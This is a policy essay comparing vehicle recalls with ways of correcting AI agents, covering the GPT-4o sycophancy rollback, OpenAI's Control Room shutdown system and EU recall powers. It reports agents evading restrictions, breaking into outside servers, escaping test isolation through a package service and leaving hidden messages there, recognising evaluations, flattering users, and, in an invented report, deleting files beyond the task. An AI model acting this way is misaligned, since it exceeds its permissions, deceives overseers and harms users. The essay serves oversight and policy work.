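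When OpenAI's long-running model hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured the resulting failures, which the company found during limited internal use. Comparing the models' attempts per refusal could have shown the change directly and fairly early.

AI companies also need a way to receive evidence from people their agents affect. A website owner who sees strange traffic should be able to ask a company whether its agents caused it, and get an answer within days. That would be easier if agents identified themselves to the sites they visit, much as Austin's police used licence plates to group violations by owner. An agent might not identify itself, so companies would still have to search their own network records when someone complains.

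Users can also help find failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to detect and diagnose misbehaviour from how people respond to it. This resembles how Tesla learned of false braking from annoyed drivers, and it probably also misses failures that don't bother the user. For example, a user who gets a good answer has no reason to complain if the agent broke into someone else's server to find it.

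OpenAI now offers its customers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and recommends human approval for consequential actions. Approval works best if requests are rare, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading them, as drivers stop watching the road.

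### Are cars a good guide to AI?

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, thinks so. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that driving software and language models work on the same principle, because both make statistical guesses about what should come next. She draws five lessons from cars:

- Automation doesn't remove human error but moves it from the driver to the programmer, where it can stay hidden for longer.
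- AI fails in ways that are hard to predict.
- A statistical estimate is no substitute for judgement when information is missing.
- AI needs continual maintenance because the world changes.
- AI can disrupt the systems around it. About 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection once trapped another driver in a traffic jam.

Cummings concludes that companies shouldn't police themselves and that regulators should set operating boundaries for AI.

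The school-bus recall is a good example of her first lesson, since the wrong priority was in Waymo's software before it caused the recalled behaviour. Her example for maintenance is weaker. She attributes Cruise's collision with an articulated bus to a model based on normal bus dimensions, but Cruise's filing describes software that detected both sections of the bus and then relied too much on the one no longer in view. That error could occur even if the model represented articulated buses accurately.

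In her essay, which covers events up to 2023, she contrasts a language model, which "may give you nonsense", with a self-driving car, which can kill you. Agents that spend money and break into government portals have since narrowed that difference, which makes her comparison of the two more relevant. But her view that language models can't assess their own uncertainty doesn't fit the recent incidents well. The models that took the hospital data and spent the cryptocurrency both questioned whether they should, but didn't stop.

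A monitor doesn't need a list of every way an AI agent might go wrong, which nobody could write even for a research assistant. Most of the incidents here involved an agent using access, money or a public channel that nobody had given it, or changing its own oversight. Companies can watch for those few kinds of action across very different tasks. This partly answers one objection to Cummings, that driving is a single task with a few hundred rules while an agent may be asked to do almost anything. Companies will still miss subtler failures, such as a plausible report with invented figures.

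Privacy is a more serious difference. A school bus camera records cars on a public street, but an agent's logs may contain a customer's medical records or trade secrets, so companies can't publish them all. An independent auditor could examine a random sample and publish the counts. That would give outsiders a usable rate, although they would have to trust the auditor to classify the cases properly.

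The comparison with cars is weakest for testing, because AI models may behave better when they detect that they are being evaluated. A Waymo car tested in a parking lot with seven school buses doesn't drive better just because engineers are watching. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Needham and colleagues that found that models can often tell when someone is evaluating them.

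If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 10% are evidence about real use. A clean record then rules out much less, as it does when a company notices only one failure in ten. If the model recognises every test, the record rules out nothing. Engineers rarely know what fraction of the tests the model recognises, so they can't easily correct for this.

Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Companies can check for a similar gap in AI agents, which may arise without anyone intending it, by comparing how often an agent breaks a rule in tests and in real use, as a share of its opportunities to do so. If the rate is much higher in real use, a good test result is weak evidence that the agent is safe to release.

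## What the vehicle record implies for correcting AI agents

If an agent breaks rules in real use, its maker has to correct it while customers are relying on it. A driverless-taxi company can send new software to every car, restrict where the cars drive until it is ready, and expect a recall query if the failure continues. An AI company could do much the same if it can reach every copy of the agent, limit what the agent does in the meantime, and verify the fix, and if an authority can reopen the case. How well these four conditions hold depends mostly on who runs the model and what the model can access.

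### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

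| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation |
| Monday, April 28 | It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
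| Friday, May 2 | It publishes a detailed explanation |

In recall terms, the new system prompt was the interim remedy and restoring the old model was the final one. The whole correction took about two days from when the problem was recognized. Waymo took 18 days from deciding to fix its school-bus software to updating the last car.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the written specification was right and the problem was in what training rewarded. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

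Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap 2.5 points toward the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 3.5 points higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher after all three.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, and most of the results were good. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery.

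Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the signals it had missed. But OpenAI's account doesn't give a rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so readers can't tell how much the rollback helped.

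### The available corrections

Restoring an earlier model is one of six main ways to correct an agent. Each has a rough counterpart among the vehicle remedies.

| Correction | Closest vehicle remedy | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | Tesla returned some cars to earlier software after the false braking | Users lose the update's improvements, and old faults return |
| Change its instructions | Waymo ranked staying stopped above making way for a school bus | The new wording can affect unrelated tasks, and the model may not follow it |
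| Filter its outputs or actions | Waymo improved its detection of construction zones | The filter blocks some harmless work and misses some harm |
| Remove tools or permissions | Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips | Legitimate tasks that need the tool fail |
| Retrain the model | Tesla updated Full Self-Driving Beta after the 2023 recall | Behaviour that was sound can get worse |
| Stop the service | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Every customer loses the service |

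A rollback works only if the earlier version didn't have the fault. It would not have fixed Waymo's flooding failure, which may have been dormant in the software for years. Even for GPT-4o, it may have been only a partial fix, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model for some time.

Changing an AI model's instructions is fast, but it gives a weaker guarantee than changing a priority in a car's code. Once the car's software has recognised a situation, the coded priority determines what the car does. A model may follow an instruction in most conversations but not in others.

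Because harmful actions are usually rare, a filter can block many more legitimate actions than harmful ones. Suppose an agent deletes a million files, 100 of them wrongly, and a filter blocks 99% of the wrong deletions and 1% of the legitimate ones. It stops 99 wrong deletions and 9,999 legitimate ones, or 101 mistakes for every success. If the filter asked the user to confirm instead of refusing, each mistake would do little harm, but the user would have to keep reading the requests.

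O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, gave an early and fairly complete account of how an AI company could organise all this. They listed five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. All five restrict access, so they work mainly as interim remedies. Repairing the model comes later, in the last stage of a four-stage process that they adapted from cybersecurity:

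1. Prepare, by choosing in advance what will trigger a correction and who can order it.
2. Monitor the model, and report worrying cases to the people who can act.
3. Carry out the correction, notify customers and authorities, and switch customers to fallback systems.
4. Repair the model, restore the service and review what went wrong.

In one of their scenarios, a company raises the number of requests that users can send each hour, which makes long-running agents practical. Journalists then discover that someone is using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from the press, as NHTSA did in Atlanta. It restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. Over the next several months it identifies the culprits, adds further tracking and restrictions, and then lifts the limit.

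Later work fills in parts of this framework. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places the corrections within a broader set of defences and adds that the corrections depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging. *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, a policy proposed by the European standards group StandICT.eu, would require companies to name who can order a recall and to hold regular rehearsals. Rehearsals seem especially worthwhile for agents, because a company that has never switched off a tool may not know which customers' systems will break.

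### Can the maker reach every copy?

A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can get a correction to every user more reliably than a carmaker can, because users don't have to install anything. About 1.2% of the cars in Tesla's Autopilot recall still lacked the remedy two years later.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, the developer can't recall them. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can publish corrected weights and urge people to switch, much as a carmaker writes to owners. But a carmaker can find owners through registration records, while the developer may have only a count of downloads. Users can also keep the faulty version if they prefer it, and some will have retrained it for their own purposes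 and would have to repeat that work on the corrected one.

An advantage of open weights is that a capable user can diagnose and repair the model without waiting for its developer. The developer can also ask companies that host the model to replace it, which might reach many users at once. Neither measure reaches every copy, so developers of open models have to find more of the faults before release.

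Even when a company can replace every copy of a model, customers may not want it to, because they build products around the model's existing behaviour, including its quirks. If a restored model formats its answers differently, a customer's billing program could stop working even if the correction worked as intended. O'Brien and colleagues recommend covering corrections in customers' contracts and agreeing on fallbacks in advance. A company could also leave the old version available for a few weeks, but the fault would stay in service too. If the fault involves one tool, a reasonable compromise is to remove that tool from the old version while customers switch.

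### Can it limit the agent in the meantime?

Waymo could guarantee no freeway failures by keeping its cars off freeways. Removing an agent's permission to take an action can be just as reliable if the company also blocks every other way to take it. For example, an agent without a delete tool can still delete files if it can write and run a program.

Unlike a car barred from freeways, an AI agent may look for another way to do what it has been kept from doing, as OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how models in a supposedly isolated test reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages. They also left files in that service as messages to one another. Nobody had meant the service for either purpose.

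A limit is therefore most reliable when a system outside the model enforces it. An operating system that blocks deletions outside one folder does so whether or not the model follows its instructions, although someone still has to configure it properly.

Limits also affect people whose use of the model was never dangerous. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, and the company conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". A ban on deleting files protects most customers but makes the agent useless to a customer who needs it to clean up old backups. The equivalent for cars would be a freeway ban that also applied to another company's delivery vans. Restricting the agent by customer or by task reduces this problem, provided the company knows which tasks are affected.

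Partial restrictions can work during development too. According to Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, OpenAI halted internal access to a long-running model that had tried to get around security restrictions, then restored limited access with new safeguards.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company now controls its models from training to release. It divides this process into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

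- **Research.** Models train without internet access, inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring here, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well can yet prevent harm by itself.
- **Internal use.** Employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work.
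- **Public release.** The most capable models also go through outside testing. After release, OpenAI investigates suspicious use across accounts and can act against the users involved.

In the research stage, OpenAI can use a central system called Control Room to halt any job that uses a frontier model. When someone orders a stop, the system marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its status and reject the request. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the maximum delay as 35 seconds. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all such requests by default. Customer products have separate shutdown arrangements.

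The speed of the switch is only part of the problem, because someone must first decide to use it. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The published timeline doesn't show how much of that time was spent deciding to stop the job and how much shutting it down. Control Room shortens only the shutdown. For this type of incident, if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically without waiting for a person to decide.

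OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. This was a stronger response than Waymo's to the school-bus failure, when the cars kept driving until the update arrived. But a company can pause a training run more easily than a service that customers pay for.

Stopping an agent has its own risks. A car that stops in its lane can block an ambulance, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it split between two places. A program that the agent has already started may also keep running after the model's output ends. Designers of agents with access to important systems need to work out a safe stopping point for each kind of task, as Cruise's designers should have done for its pullover maneuver.

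OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something the company was still working toward. The paper describes OpenAI's own arrangements, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes each review. An internal safety group checks some of these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

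### Can anyone verify the fix?

An agent's working environment is already software, so engineers can make a nearly exact copy of the situation in which the agent failed and run the old and new versions of the agent through it thousands of times overnight. This is a large advantage over testing vehicles. Waymo can simulate a school bus, but a simulated street leaves out much of a real one.

The main difficulty is that retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Adjusting a network to stop one action alters weights that also affect many other actions. The GPT-4o update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, but it weakened a protection that had been working.

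Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours that matter, and retraining has a 0.5% chance of making each one worse. On average, five get worse. Even if the company tests 800 of the behaviours, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) that at least one of the 200 untested behaviours gets worse. These figures are invented, and real behaviours are not independent, but they show why testing only the corrected fault isn't enough.

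So a company should prefer the narrowest correction that works. If removing one permission prevents the harm, it can do that first and then retrain the agent without rushing. It also needs to keep the old version and its test results, because without them it can't tell whether a new complaint is about a new fault.

Because the agent may detect when it is being tested, the best check on a fix is how often the agent repeats the behaviour in ordinary use, as a share of the occasions when it could have.

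### Who can reopen the case?

NHTSA could open a recall query on Waymo's school-bus remedy even if Waymo considered the matter closed. The closest legal equivalent for AI is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes disabling a system's use in the definition of a recall. Under *Article 20*, on the European Commission's site, the provider of a high-risk system must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if the provider has "reason to consider" that the system breaks the Act's rules. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

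This trigger is stricter in one way than the one for Part 573 reports. A company has to act as soon as it has good reason to suspect a defect, so it can't delay by not deciding whether a problem is one. But the article doesn't require a public report. It also covers only systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, so many general-purpose agents would fall outside it.

The duty also hasn't taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the delay the Commission proposed in 2025 became law in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the duty now starts on December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

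The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

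So far the Commission has requested information. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations, after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A recall power would have been of limited use in the Hugging Face case anyway, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one OpenAI didn't plan to release.

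A European authority can therefore intervene, but Article 93 doesn't set a date for checking whether a correction worked. NHTSA has no fixed date either.

### A public correction report

AI companies could file a public correction report modelled on Part 573 that includes a later check of the remedy. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update already contains much of what such a report would need, including dates, a probable cause, the missed signals and the remedy. The developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but likened the longer one to a good outage postmortem, the analysis that engineers write after a service fails. Willison (2025) also praised its detail on how OpenAI tests updates.

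OpenAI chose to publish that account, but it doesn't always disclose incidents. Its leadership kept the wiki incident hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters reporting cited by TechRadar. Under its current policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the internal safety group settles disagreements. A legal duty to disclose incidents would take that decision away from the company.

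The duty to report should apply when a company changes or restricts a released agent because its behaviour could harm someone, even if it hasn't yet. A company can argue for months about whether something is a defect, but not about the date it removed a permission. Companies might delay restrictions to avoid reporting them, so the first filing could be a single paragraph, with the rest due once the cause is known.

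The following report is for an invented coding agent that deletes files outside its task. Days count from the release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4 of the agent, available only on the company's servers |
| Population | 40,000 customer accounts |
| Behaviour | When the disk fills up during a task, the agent may delete files outside the project folder to make room |
| Known events | 38, in 9,500 tasks in which the disk filled up (0.4%) |
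| Harm | Six customers lost files they couldn't restore |
| Cause | Training rewarded finished tasks, and no test checked files outside the project |
| Chronology | Day 6: first event, found later in the logs. Day 24: first complaint. Day 30: company recognises the failure |
| Interim remedy | Day 30: the operating system blocks deletions outside the project folder |
| Final remedy | Day 52: a retrained model reaches every account, and the block stays |
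| Side effects | Customers who use the agent to clean up disks must grant access to each folder |
| Evidence for the fix | No attempted deletions outside the project in 3,000 varied tests with a full disk |
| Advice to customers | Check for missing files and restore them from backups |
| Later check | Day 142: an outside auditor reports attempted deletions per task with a full disk |

The cause is an omission in the specification: nobody had told the agent what to leave alone when it runs out of space, or tested whether it would. If the tests are independent, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, at least a fourfold improvement.

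The later check has to count attempted deletions, because the block would prevent deletions even if the retraining had achieved nothing. Finding no deleted files would show only that the block works. If disks keep filling up at the same rate, there will be 28,500 such tasks in 90 days, and the auditor should find about 114 blocked attempts if the model hasn't changed. If there are none, the rate of attempts is probably below 1 in 9,500 tasks. The auditor should also check for new faults the retraining may have caused.

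Part 573 has no field for this. For a hosted model, progress reports that count repaired copies would reach 100% within days, and the public would learn nothing from later reports.

### Trade secrets, cost and security

Companies could reasonably object that describing a cause reveals how they train their models. But they need to disclose very little. The example names what training rewarded without giving the data, the code or the method, and OpenAI voluntarily revealed about as much in 2025. Details could go to the regulator in a confidential annex, but the public version should always state a cause. Many of Waymo's filings are hard to interpret because that field is empty.

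A stronger objection is that the duty would produce too many reports and cost too much. AI companies adjust their models constantly, and a report for each adjustment would make the important ones hard to find. Limiting the duty to corrections for potentially harmful behaviour would exclude most changes of tone and format. Outside checks would cost the most. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that it used about $400,000 in API credits (paid access to AI models) to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and its staff visited OpenAI's premises three times. Counting blocked deletions in a log should cost far less than investigating such a complex, serious case, and regulators could reserve full investigations for failures that recur or do serious damage. Small developers might need less demanding requirements, or help paying for the auditor.

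O'Brien and colleagues also note that corrections can damage a company's reputation, finances and legal position. If only careful companies report, they will look the worst, as they can in recall counts. Requiring every company to file the same report reduces this problem, but a company that avoids looking for faults would still have less to report. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect logs and to fine companies for false reports, as Cruise was fined.

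The security objection to publishing a precise description is that it tells attackers how to trigger the fault. A company that hosts its model can contain the fault first and publish a few days later, as software companies often do with security flaws. If containment takes longer, the company can withhold the exact trigger until the fix is complete but still publish the dates and the type of harm.

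This reply doesn't work for downloaded weights, because some copies will never receive the fix. Publishing the trigger helps attackers find those copies, but if the developer withholds it, the owners won't know about a danger that only they can correct. The developer could warn the known hosting companies privately and give the public a general description with instructions for blocking the action. That would be enough for the file-deleting agent, since anyone can restrict a program to one folder. If users can't block a fault from outside the model, the safest advice may be to stop using the model.
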